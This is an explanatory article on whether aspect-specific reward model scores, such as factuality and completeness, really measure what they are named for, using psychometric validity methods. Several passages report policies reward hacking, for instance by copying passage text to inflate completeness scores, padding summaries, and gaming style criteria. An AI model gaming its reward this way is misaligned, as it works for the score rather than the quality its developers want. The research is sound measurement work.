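# Convergent and discriminant validity of aspect-specific reward models

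## What is an aspect-specific reward model, and what would make it valid?

A reward model scores responses to prompts, and developers use the scores to train a language model. Most reward models give one number for general quality, the overall reward. An aspect-specific reward model gives a number for one named quality, such as factuality, completeness or safety, and developers usually combine several of these aspect scores. Developers also choose the names, and nothing in the training procedure guarantees that a score called "factuality" measures factuality, or that it measures anything different from a score called "completeness". Psychologists had the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence, and from the 1950s onwards they developed methods for dealing with it.

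### From pairwise choices to a training signal

Developers usually learn the overall reward from comparisons. They show people a prompt with two responses and ask which response is better. To turn such choices into scores they need an assumption about how the two are related, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ on prompt $x$ as

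$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The reward model is normally itself a language model, to which developers attach a small extra layer (a "head") that outputs a single number. Training then minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ averaged over all the pairs, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one.

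This formula does not include the reasons for a choice, so an annotator who picks an answer for its accuracy and one who picks it for its confident tone contribute the same data point.

Next comes the policy, the language model that developers want to improve. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that well-scored responses become more likely and badly scored ones less likely. To stop the policy from drifting too far from its starting point, developers subtract a penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes the penalised reward as

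$$r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $r_\phi$ is the learned reward model, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers who use aspect scores put a combination of them in place of $r_\phi$, most simply a weighted sum.

### Four ways to obtain aspect scores

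The most direct way is to train a separate model for each quality. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is the classic example, though now mainly of historical interest. It used T5-large, a tiny model by today's standards, to answer questions from supplied Wikipedia passages. Workers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers used these marks to train a relevance model (which also covered repetition and incoherence), a factuality model and a completeness model. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, the factuality model does the same for each whole sentence, and the completeness model gives one score to the entire answer. The researchers added the three models' scores, with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Human evaluators found fewer errors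 of every type in the resulting policy's answers than in those of a policy trained on overall preference. The advantage in general quality was slimmer, with evaluators rating the new policy better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and tied in the rest.

Several heads can instead share one model, which takes less compute. The reward model in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) has a final layer that outputs five numbers, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *IntelliAsk* (2026), on generating research questions, froze a 20-billion-parameter model and trained only a small head for each objective. Sharing affects validity because all the heads use the same representation. In the simplest design, which *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) analyses, the score for aspect $k$ is $r_k = \mathbf{w}_k^\top f(x,y)$, where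 $f$ is the shared model's internal representation of the prompt and response and $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the head's weight vector. If two heads end up with nearly the same weights, they will rank responses in nearly the same order, even if they are named for different aspects.

Developers can also skip the training of a reward model and prompt an existing language model, an LLM judge, to check a response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt about a museum exhibit. One criterion asks whether the response contains exactly five artifacts, and another whether its language stimulates curiosity. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the judge's answers into a reward by

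$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Their rubrics for medical and scientific questions have 7 to 20 items, with a weight of 1.0 for essential items and 0.3 for optional ones. Oddly enough, their best variant overall does away with the separate scores. It hands the judge the whole rubric and takes back one rating from 1 to 10, which leaves no aspect scores to validate. The choice of judge matters too: *Judging the Judges* (2026) held the rubric fixed, varied the judge, and found meaningful differences in the trained policy.

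Finally, a program can do the scoring, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution, running code against test cases, or counting the errors that a grammar checker flags. Gunjal and colleagues treat a correctness check as a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. *Autorubric* (2026) contrasts such checks with judges' rubric scores, which are interpretable but can't be verified deterministically. A grammar checker gives the same count every time, but it counts rule violations. If a developer labels that count "clarity", the program provides no evidence that the label is correct.

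### Why developers split the reward

One reason to score aspects separately is to see trade-offs between them that a single score would hide. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the policy trained on overall preference made far fewer factual errors than the model it started from, but more errors of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence.

Developers can also change the weights without collecting new labels. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, average answer length rose from about 75 to 110, and the share of sentences that the factuality model passed rose from 76% to 86%. An aspect score can also be useful where it disagrees with overall preference. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) trained separate models for a dozen principles and fitted their weights to human choices. Only the sycophancy model received a negative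 weight, because people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic response. Developers can override that weight because the scores are separate. Williams notes that doing so slightly reduces measured performance on the dataset but may improve what developers care about.

Another hope is that narrow questions give cleaner labels. In the study by Wu and colleagues, pairs of workers agreed on relevance errors for 83% of sentence parts, on factual errors for 92% of sentences and on completeness for 85% of answers. The researchers report that agreement on pairwise preference was lower. The completeness figure is less impressive than it looks because workers marked 75% of answers as incomplete, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 63% of the time. The completeness model also picked the better answer in 70.9% of pairs, against 57.2% for the overall preference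 model. But the researchers built the completeness pairs by computing how well each answer covered the relevant passage sentences, while the preference pairs came from workers' direct choices. Some of the gap may therefore come from more consistent labels and not from completeness being easier to judge. Williams likewise found single principles much easier to predict than overall preference, but the labels for the principles came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and the overall labels came from people. The difference may arise because a model's labels are easier to learn than people's.

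The last motive is resistance to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of improving its responses. Gunjal and colleagues argue that preference-based reward models tend to overfit surface features such as length and formatting, and they propose explicit criteria as a remedy. Other results suggest that this remedy is partial at best. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the combined rubric score as another proxy, and in the training run that *Autorubric* describes, the policy improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while some factual criteria stayed unmet. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74 as the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. It is debatable whether the completeness score failed in that case,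 since an answer that copies everything leaves little out.

### A good predictor with the wrong name

All four motives depend on each score measuring the attribute it is named after. The Nemotron reward model shows how this can fail in a system that looks excellent by the usual standard. It scored 92.0% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can pick the better of two responses, and 93.7% on the reasoning category. Its developers argued that models with several attributes are better at separating real helpfulness from artifacts such as length.

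*RM-Bench* (2024) then examined the output called "correctness" using right and wrong answers, each in a concise and a verbose version, and plotted the correctness score against the verbosity score. A valid correctness score should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whatever their style. This was largely true in the simpler domains, but the two groups overlapped heavily in mathematics and code, where correctness is least a matter of opinion. The 92.0% describes the model's overall reward, so the model could predict which response people would prefer even though its correctness score often failed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

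Some of the trouble may come from the labels. The attributes come from a dataset whose annotation guidelines appear in *HelpSteer* (2023). For "correctness", annotators had to consider both whether a response was free of mistakes and whether it covered everything the instruction required. A head that reproduced these ratings perfectly would still mix accuracy with completeness.

### What validity means

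In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Its chief innovation was the idea of construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. In the more familiar criterion-oriented procedure, researchers give people the test, obtain an independent measure of the outcome of interest, and compute the correlation. Reward model benchmarks follow this procedure, with preferred responses as the criterion. This criterion is reasonable for an overall reward, whose purpose is to predict preference, but wrong for a factuality score.

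Many qualities have no fully satisfactory criterion against which to check a score. Psychologists call such a quality a construct, meaning something that a score is meant to measure but that no one can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl proposed validating the score by using the theory of the construct to predict how a measure of it should behave, then checking whether the score behaves that way. Smith's *On construct validity*, a review written fifty years later, describes this as basic theory testing. For example, a factuality score should fall when someone replaces a correct date with a wrong one, but it should hardly change when someone makes the same sentence more elegant. Each successful prediction adds some support for the score's validity, but no single study establishes it.

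The psychologist Samuel Messick later argued that validity is a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions people base on a test score, not a property of the score itself. The same "safety" score might therefore be valid for finding the worst responses in a batch but invalid for certifying that a medical answer will do no harm. Using it as a training signal needs its own evidence.

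Reliability is the share of variation in a score that is not random error. A reliable score can still be consistently wrong, as it would be if a grammar checker were labelled "clarity". Random error weakens correlations, so two unreliable measures of the same quality can look like measures of different qualities.

Convergent validity is evidence that different methods of scoring the same quality agree. Discriminant validity is evidence that scores for different qualities can be told apart. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates both with mathematics benchmarks. A model that does better than average on one should do better than average on another, but this agreement should be somewhat specific to mathematics. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) is stricter, requiring correlation "with, and only with, tests for similar phenomena". *Measurement Without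 Validity* (2026) likewise states that a score should not correlate with conceptually unrelated measures.

Aspect scores rarely allow such a clean test, because the qualities they measure are usually related. A writer who knows the subject will often produce an answer that is more accurate, more complete and easier to follow. We should therefore expect some correlation between valid factuality and completeness scores, and requiring zero correlation would reject good measures. It is hard to determine how much of the correlation comes from the qualities themselves.

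### Reward models as evaluation metrics

People who build automatic metrics, the programs and models that grade generated text in translation and summarisation research, already know these problems. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and metrics are largely the same kind of instrument. Both score generated text, both should agree with human judgment, and both pick up spurious correlations. Yet the two research communities ignore each other, and citations from one field to the other make up fewer than 10% of the total. Aspect scores bring the fields closer still, since rubric criteria resemble the qualities that dedicated metrics have long assessed. They also share an old problem with metrics, which is that researchers' definitions vary widely, as Gehrmann notes, even for a popular notion such as "hallucination rate".

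Gehrmann backed the argument with two small experiments. On hard translation pairs from a reward model benchmark, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters chose the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. It did clearly worse on translation into English, with 59% against 71% from German and 77% from Chinese, so the result shows only that the benchmark lacked a small specialised baseline. Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge, because reward models must cover many more tasks and reflect the policies of the organisations that build them. Goodhart's law is also a concern. It holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, so a metric that grades finished systems well may become unreliable when a policy is trained against it.

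In the other experiment, LLM judges assessed whether a summary was attributable to its source article, using about 7,800 examples with human labels. The best judge reached a correlation of 0.50 with those labels, while a dedicated model trained on data of the same kind reached 0.59. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed on 89% of cases, compared with 73% agreement among human raters. Gehrmann suggests that the two models rely on similar features in the text. These are judges, not trained reward models, and flaws in the human labels may explain part of the gap. Still, the agreement between the two models is weak evidence of convergent validity, because two language models following the same instructions are hardly different methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several qualities, each scored by several methods, addresses this weakness.

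## How does a multitrait-multimethod design separate a quality from the way it is scored?

A score depends on both the quality it is meant to measure and the procedure used to measure it. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a "trait-method unit". The trait is the quality, and the method is every feature of the procedure that could also be used to measure a different quality. For a reward model, the method includes the backbone (the language model underneath the scoring heads), the source of the labels, the annotation guidelines and the rating scale.

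Scores can correlate simply because they were produced by the same method. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voices. He thought this was unreasonably high and attributed it to halo, the influence of a rater's general impression on ratings of separate qualities. But a high correlation can also mean that two qualities are related, and common sense is a poor way to decide between the explanations. Campbell and Fiske proposed scoring each of at least two qualities by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one matrix.

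### The matrix and its four criteria

The reliability diagonal of the matrix holds each score's correlation with a repeat of the same measurement. The validity diagonal holds the correlations between scores for the same quality by different methods, such as a factuality head and human factuality ratings. The remaining entries are correlations between scores for different qualities. They are called heterotrait-monomethod values if one method produced both scores and heterotrait-heteromethod values if two methods did. Heterotrait-heteromethod values serve as a baseline because the scores share neither quality nor method.

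Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. Scores for the same quality by different methods should correlate significantly, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of these validity values should be higher than the baseline correlations in its row and column.
3. Each validity value should also be higher than the correlations between either score and the same method's scores for other qualities.
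4. The qualities should correlate with one another in the same pattern, whichever methods produce the scores.

The demand for agreement concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed even to beat the baseline. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to measure the similarity of patterns by listing the correlations among the qualities under each method, then correlating the two lists. A result near 1 means that the qualities correlate in much the same pattern under both methods.

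In one of the earliest such matrices, from 1934, schoolchildren rated their peers on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test covered the same four traits. The peer ratings were reliable (.74 to .89), but they correlated .63 to .78 with one another and only .10 to .16 with the word-association scores for the same traits. Someone who had only the peer ratings could not have told whether the children were distinguishing four traits. A developer with a single multi-head reward model has much the same problem in telling whether its heads measure different qualities.

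### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. A reward model has one head for factuality (FR) and one for completeness (CR), and human annotators rate the same responses for factuality (FH) and completeness (CH). Reliabilities are in brackets.

| | FR | CR | FH | CH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR | (.90) | | | |
| CR | .80 | (.90) | | |
| FH | .45 | .38 | (.70) | |
| CH | .40 | .50 | .35 | (.70) |

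The scores from each head converge with human ratings of the same quality, correlating at .45 for factuality and .50 for completeness. Random error limits these correlations. With reliabilities of .90 and .70, two otherwise perfect measures of one quality would correlate at only $\sqrt{.90 \times .70} = .79$.

Both validity values are also higher than the baseline correlations of .40 and .38. The smallest margin is .05, which could be due to chance with a modest number of responses.

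The heads fail the comparison with scores from the same method. They correlate .80 with each other, far above their validity values of .45 and .50. The factuality head shares 64% of its variance (the squared correlation) with the completeness head and 20% with human judgments of factuality. Correcting for noise in the human ratings, by dividing the validity values by the ceiling of .79, raises them to .57 and .63, which is still below .80. The human ratings pass the same comparison because they correlate only .35 with each other.

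If accurate answers tended to be complete as strongly as the heads' scores suggest, the correlation between the two qualities should be similar whichever method did the scoring. It is .35 when annotators score both qualities, .40 and .38 when a head scores one and annotators score the other, and .80 only when both scores come from the reward model. Whether .80 is by itself too high for two distinct scores is a question for formal tests on the same numbers. The pattern criterion doesn't apply here because two qualities give only one correlation per method, so there is no pattern to compare. Adding a third quality, such as clarity, would give three correlations per method.

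A simple model shows what these comparisons measure. Suppose that a score for quality $q$ by method $m$ is a sum

$$s_{qm} = a\,T_q + b\,M_m + e_{qm}$$

where $T_q$ is the true level of the quality, $M_m$ is the contribution of the method and $e_{qm}$ is random error. Let $s$, $T$ and $M$ have variance 1, and let quality and method be unrelated. Write $\rho_T$ for the correlation between two qualities and $\rho_M$ for the correlation between two methods' contributions. Then the expected correlations are

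| Pair of scores | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Same quality, different methods | $a^2 + b^2\rho_M$ |
| Different qualities, same method | $a^2\rho_T + b^2$ |
| Different qualities, different methods | $a^2\rho_T + b^2\rho_M$ |

A validity value exceeds the baseline by $a^2(1-\rho_T)$, the variance specific to one quality, and a same-method value exceeds it by $b^2(1-\rho_M)$, the variance specific to one method. In the invented matrix, the averages give about .09 for quality and .41 for the heads' method. These estimates are rough because the model gives heads and annotators the same weights $a$ and $b$, and real weights would differ.

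The design is weaker when two methods have something in common, which the model represents as $\rho_M$ above zero. Every correlation between the methods then rises, including the validity values, and the estimate of method variance shrinks. Campbell and Fiske met this problem in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge with verbal and pictorial questions. An earlier analysis had attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, a little over 21% to the form of the questions and a little over 11% to their content. They considered the general factor uninterpretable because it could be either practical competence or skill at multiple-choice tests, which both forms used. In such a case, the validity values can be interpreted only by how far they differ from the baseline.

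### What counts as a different method?

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale, which runs from agreement between the most similar methods possible to agreement between the most different. Agreement between two heads that share a backbone and training labels falls near the reliability end, as does agreement between two LLM judges trained on similar data. To get closer to validity, a developer can compare a head with a more independent method. In increasing order of independence, the options are a model on another backbone, a model trained on labels from another source, human raters, and a programmed check.

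Heads on the same backbone do not give identical scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) froze a small Gemma model and trained ten heads on it with the same data, and the variance of the ten scores for a response averaged above 4. Comparing separately trained heads is a useful way to estimate reliability because a finished head always gives the same text the same score, so running it twice would give a meaningless reliability of 1.

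Comparing reward models built on different base models helps remove systematic bias as well as random variation. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on different base models with identical data and settings, and found systematic differences in the values they favoured. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also rank text from their own base model higher than other reward models do, even after separating the models by training data.

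But changing the backbone does not fix flaws in the labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five versions of T5 that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times. When used to pick the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Yet combining the models did not eliminate reward hacking, because they shared some errors. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. If a factuality head on Llama and a factuality head on Gemma were both trained on labels from annotators who favored longer responses, they will agree partly because both reward length.

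Labels from a second source deal with that problem if the source really is different. Annotation guidelines matter as much as annotators, because two groups of people who rate correctness by the HelpSteer guidelines will both mix in completeness. Two datasets labelled by the same language model also count as one source.

LLM judges can agree with each other more closely than they agree with people. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three judges and three people rated outputs on a five-point scale. Ratings correlated at about .83 between two judges, .71 between two humans, and .65 between a judge and a human. If all the ratings measured one quality with independent errors, the correlation between a judge and a human should be about $\sqrt{.83 \times .71} = .77$. The lower observed correlation suggests that the judges share something that the humans don't, or the reverse. Averaging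 the ratings within each group raised the correlation between the groups to .78, as expected if individual errors cancel, but averaging can't remove an error that all three judges make.

*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) frames this as a multitrait-multimethod model. It writes judge $j$'s score as $J_j = t + c + e_j$, where $t$ is true quality, $c$ is an error common to all the judges, and $e_j$ is the judge's own error. If these parts are unrelated, the covariance between two judges is $\operatorname{Var}(t) + \operatorname{Var}(c)$, while the covariance between a judge and an outside measure free of $c$ is $\operatorname{Var}(t)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $\operatorname{Var}(c)$, the size of the common error. If the outside measure is a set of human labels that also contain some of $c$, the data may provide very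 little information about its size.

Human raters don't share a backbone with the reward model, but their ratings also show halo effects. Some of this halo comes from having one person rate every quality at once. In a study of group behaviour that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, observers rated people's popularity and expansiveness in a single task, and the two ratings correlated .84 in one setting and .73 in another. When the measures came from separate tasks, they correlated .47 and .32. A developer could therefore have one group of annotators rate factuality and another rate completeness.

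It is hard to say whether LLM judges show more halo than human raters do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined 12 judges scoring essays and measured halo as the correlation left between a rater's scores for different traits after a statistical model had accounted for the expected scores. This correlation averaged .26 for the judges and ranged from .15 to .49. For human raters, it ranged from .00 to .26 when the model was fitted to humans alone, but from .36 to .59 for the same humans when it was fitted to humans and judges together. The paper leaves the question unresolved. Comparing halo across methods requires the same scales and statistical treatment, which few comparisons of reward models with annotators would have.

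A programmed check is the most independent option, since a general impression of the answer cannot influence a string comparison. An example from psychology shows what such a check can reveal. Students' ratings of their peers' intelligence and effort correlated .66, while objective measures of the two correlated only .10. Rated intelligence correlated .46 with measured intelligence, but it correlated equally with measured effort, so the first correlation is weak evidence that the ratings captured intelligence in particular.

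A check can be independent of the head but irrelevant to the quality. Campbell and Fiske require each method to suit the quality as its users conceive it, which rules out word count as a measure of completeness. Comparison with known answers suits factuality on short questions but is a weak test of a long biography. If a head and a check disagree, either or both may be faulty, or "factuality" may not be a single quality. Whether a feature is a method effect also depends on the quality being scored. Length is a method effect in a factuality score, but a verbosity head should detect it.

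### Which units should the correlations compare?

Psychologists usually correlate scores across people. For reward models there are several candidates, and they can give very different answers.

The easiest choice is to pool all the responses to all the prompts. This mixes two relationships. Let $u(x)$ be a score's average on prompt $x$ and $d(x,y)$ the amount by which response $y$ departs from that average. Then for factuality and completeness scores

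$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_F, r_C) = \operatorname{Cov}(u_F, u_C) + \operatorname{Cov}(d_F, d_C).$$

Easy prompts tend to get answers that are both accurate and complete, and hard prompts tend to get answers that are neither, so the heads' average scores for each prompt can correlate strongly even if the heads distinguish the qualities well within a prompt. Suppose half of each score's variance lies between prompts and half within them. If the prompt averages correlate .90 and the deviations from those averages correlate .30, the pooled correlation is .60.

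Pooling has a further problem with models trained on pairwise choices. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$, does not change the Bradley–Terry training objective, so part of $u(x)$ is arbitrary. Two separately trained models may have different constants, which would lower their pooled correlation, while heads on a shared backbone may have similar ones, which would raise it. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. Models trained on ratings of single responses do not have this problem.

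Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt removes both $u(x)$ and the arbitrary constant. These differences are usually the right unit for validating a training signal. For example, when a developer samples several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, only the differences affect the choice. The differences are noisier, however, because subtraction removes the variation between prompts but keeps the random error of both scores. A reliability of .90 for pooled responses therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for the differences, and reliability needs to be estimated again on them.

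Averages per system are the natural unit for a leaderboard. Averaging cancels much of the random error, which tends to raise correlations, and systems that are better in general will tend to be better at everything. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' questionnaire answers about their own verbosity with human ratings of their responses. The correlation was .40 across the averages of 25 models. In the same data, the mean correlation was .22 when each of 20 prompts was analysed separately, and the standardised regression coefficient for individual ratings was only .08. The .40 correlation was not clearly above zero because it was based on only 25 averages. The two smaller values were, although one of them was so under just one of several ways of calculating the error.

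Whatever the unit, the sample has to vary in the qualities being measured. If a strong policy wrote all the responses and nearly all of them are complete, completeness scores will have low reliability and low correlations with everything. Campbell and Fiske consider it worse when the range is narrower for some qualities than for others, because one score then looks less valid than the others only because of the sample. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly argues that a judge's reliability depends on the range of responses as well as on the judge. It adds that agreement across repeated runs of one prompt reflects only the randomness of text generation. Researchers have to vary the wording of the rubric to find out whether a judge's scores depend on it.

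### How have researchers used the design on language models?

Most of the recent work is about the traits of language models themselves, with models as the units. The largest study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The traits were 11 concepts that the benchmarks are supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal. The methods were features of benchmark design, including how answers are scored. The study then correlated the models' rankings on 48 benchmarks, after dropping the other eight because of saturation or formatting problems.

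Benchmarks for different capabilities often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability, so reasoning and knowledge were hard to tell apart. Method effects were also strong. Rankings for gender bias agreed more closely with the same benchmark's rankings for racial bias than with other benchmarks' rankings for gender bias, which is the same failure as in the invented example. In a regression on reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, shared use of an LLM judge predicted similarity with a coefficient of .53, while the coefficient for a shared concept was −.06. These benchmarks were not designed to cross every concept with every scoring format, so the regression may not cleanly separate the effects of concept and format. The result is still a reason not to count a judge's ratings of several criteria as independent evidence.

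Desai and colleagues present refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) as an exception because predicting models' answers required a separate latent trait for each. That conclusion is debatable, because models that scored well on refusal scored badly on over-refusal, which would also happen if both benchmarks measured a single tendency to refuse but scored it in opposite directions. The study's shared-trait model could not represent such an inverse relationship.

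Contreras used methods that differ much more from one another. The traits were responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity, and the methods were questionnaires that the models answered, human ratings, ratings by three LLM judges, and counts of features in the text. Human and judge ratings correlated .51 on average, but questionnaire scores correlated only .09 with human ratings. For responsiveness, questionnaire scores correlated .53 with the judges' ratings and .18 with the human ratings. A researcher who had checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have concluded that it worked. However, the gap between .53 and .18 was only just significant in a single uncorrected test. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for the human ratings, so the two sets of ratings seem to measure somewhat different things.

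The matrix that Contreras labels multitrait-multimethod is weaker evidence. It correlates the five traits with the Big Five personality traits from a standard human questionnaire. Both sets of traits are measured by self-report, and no trait appears in both, so the matrix has no validity diagonal. None of the 25 correlations was significant after correction, but with only 25 models this is little evidence that the traits are distinct.

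*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), an older study, is also limited by its reliance on self-report. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, under 1,250 variations of the prompt, and used the variations as the units of analysis. For discriminant validity, they required the correlation for matching traits to exceed the others by at least .40 on average. This is a demanding margin, but two questionnaires that a model answers on a rating scale are similar methods, so agreement between them is closer to evidence of reliability than to evidence about behaviour.

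Low correlations between different traits are weak evidence of discriminant validity unless different measures of the same trait agree. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared psychological profiles that two tools, SEANCE and LangExtract, derived from text. Matching traits correlated only .06 on average across the tools, and different traits correlated about as weakly. The paper takes the low correlations between different traits as a sign that neither tool confuses them, but two sets of random numbers would correlate just as weakly.

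*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework rather than measured correlations. Its traits are a model's instability, its position on an issue and the range of views it covers, and its methods are changes to the prompt, such as paraphrase, a persona or another language. Because the framework assigns different methods to different traits, it can't be used as it stands to compute the correlation between two traits scored by the same method, which is needed to tell trait from method. A reward-model study would have the same problem if it checked factuality only with a program and completeness only with human raters. For scores of individual texts, the most convenient existing dataset is SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that people rated on four qualities.

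## Which statistical tests show that two aspect scores are distinct?

The factuality and completeness heads in the invented example correlate .80. Since both scores contain random error, whatever they measure must be more closely related than that. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) therefore defines two measures as having discriminant validity if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough for researchers to regard them as measures of different things. Researchers still have to decide what counts as error and how low is low enough, and the common tests give different answers.

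### Correction for unreliability

The simplest correction divides the correlation between two scores by the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

$$\hat\rho_{XY} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{r_{XX}\, r_{YY}}}$$

Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the two heads from .80 to $.80/\sqrt{.90 \times .90} = .89$, and the correlation between human ratings of the same two qualities from .35 to $.35/\sqrt{.70 \times .70} = .50$.

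The threshold is a matter of convention. Rönkkö and Cho found that organisational researchers almost always treat a correlation above .9 as a problem and one below .8 as harmless. They disagree about values in between. One team accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at .83, while another criticised grit as redundant with conscientiousness at .84. By this convention, the correlations between human ratings are low enough to be harmless, while those between the heads fall in the disputed range.

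The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. Heads from one training run probably violate this assumption, because chance variation in training can make the shared model overvalue some phrase, which raises both scores at once. This shared error inflates the uncorrected correlation of .80, and the correction magnifies the inflation. A developer can reduce the problem by correlating the factuality head from one run with the completeness head from another. The corrected value can also exceed 1, which is impossible for a correlation. If both heads had a reliability of .75, the corrected value would be 1.07.

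Much depends on where the reliabilities come from. A convenient source is internal consistency, the agreement among the items that make up a score, such as a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on the criteria of a rubric. The usual coefficient for such verdicts is KR-20, the twentieth formula in a 1937 paper by Kuder and Richardson:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

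Here $K$ is the number of criteria, $p_j$ is the share of responses that pass criterion $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* tested whether KR-20 describes the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists. The answers had been built from the checklist points, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was .5223 for the judge's verdicts and .5231 for the correct ones, although the judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. In simulations at that error rate, KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

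The close match was partly luck. KR-20 would have averaged .470 if the judge's errors had been independent, but they clustered within answers, which made them look like real differences between answers and raised KR-20. Halo could also raise a score's apparent reliability, and so shrink the correction in the cases where the score most needs scrutiny.

KR-20 also treats the choice of checklist points as a source of error. If two aspect scores each had a KR-20 of .52, correcting for unreliability would raise a correlation of .40 between them to .77, even if the judge never made a mistake. This correction makes sense if the checklist is a sample of the points an answer might cover, but much less sense if it is the complete definition of the quality.

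The same paper warns developers who apply a pass mark to an aspect score not to read two other statistics from test theory, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, as the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision. At four pass marks, the judge's decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time, while the dependability index ranged from .52 to .74 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy from .75 to .88. Even when computed on the correct verdicts, the two statistics were only .54 to .68 and .75 to .85. The paper recommends computing any such coefficient on correct labels too, and reporting the two kinds of error separately. This judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. These rates come from one judge and answers to 13 questions, so they may not hold for other judges, but the objection to the coefficients doesn't depend on them.

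### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

Marketing researchers introduced the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, in 2015, and others have since applied it to LLM judges' scores on Arena-Hard Auto, a chatbot benchmark. It needs no separate estimate of reliability. For factuality and completeness it is

$$\text{HTMT} = \frac{\bar r_{FC}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{FF}\;\bar r_{CC}}}$$

where $\bar r_{FC}$ is the average correlation between a factuality item and a completeness item, and $\bar r_{FF}$ and $\bar r_{CC}$ are the average correlations among items for the same quality. The usual threshold is .85, or .90 for qualities that are closely related in theory. Rönkkö and Cho prove that the ratio is the correction for unreliability in another form, with standardised alpha, a measure of internal consistency, as the reliability.

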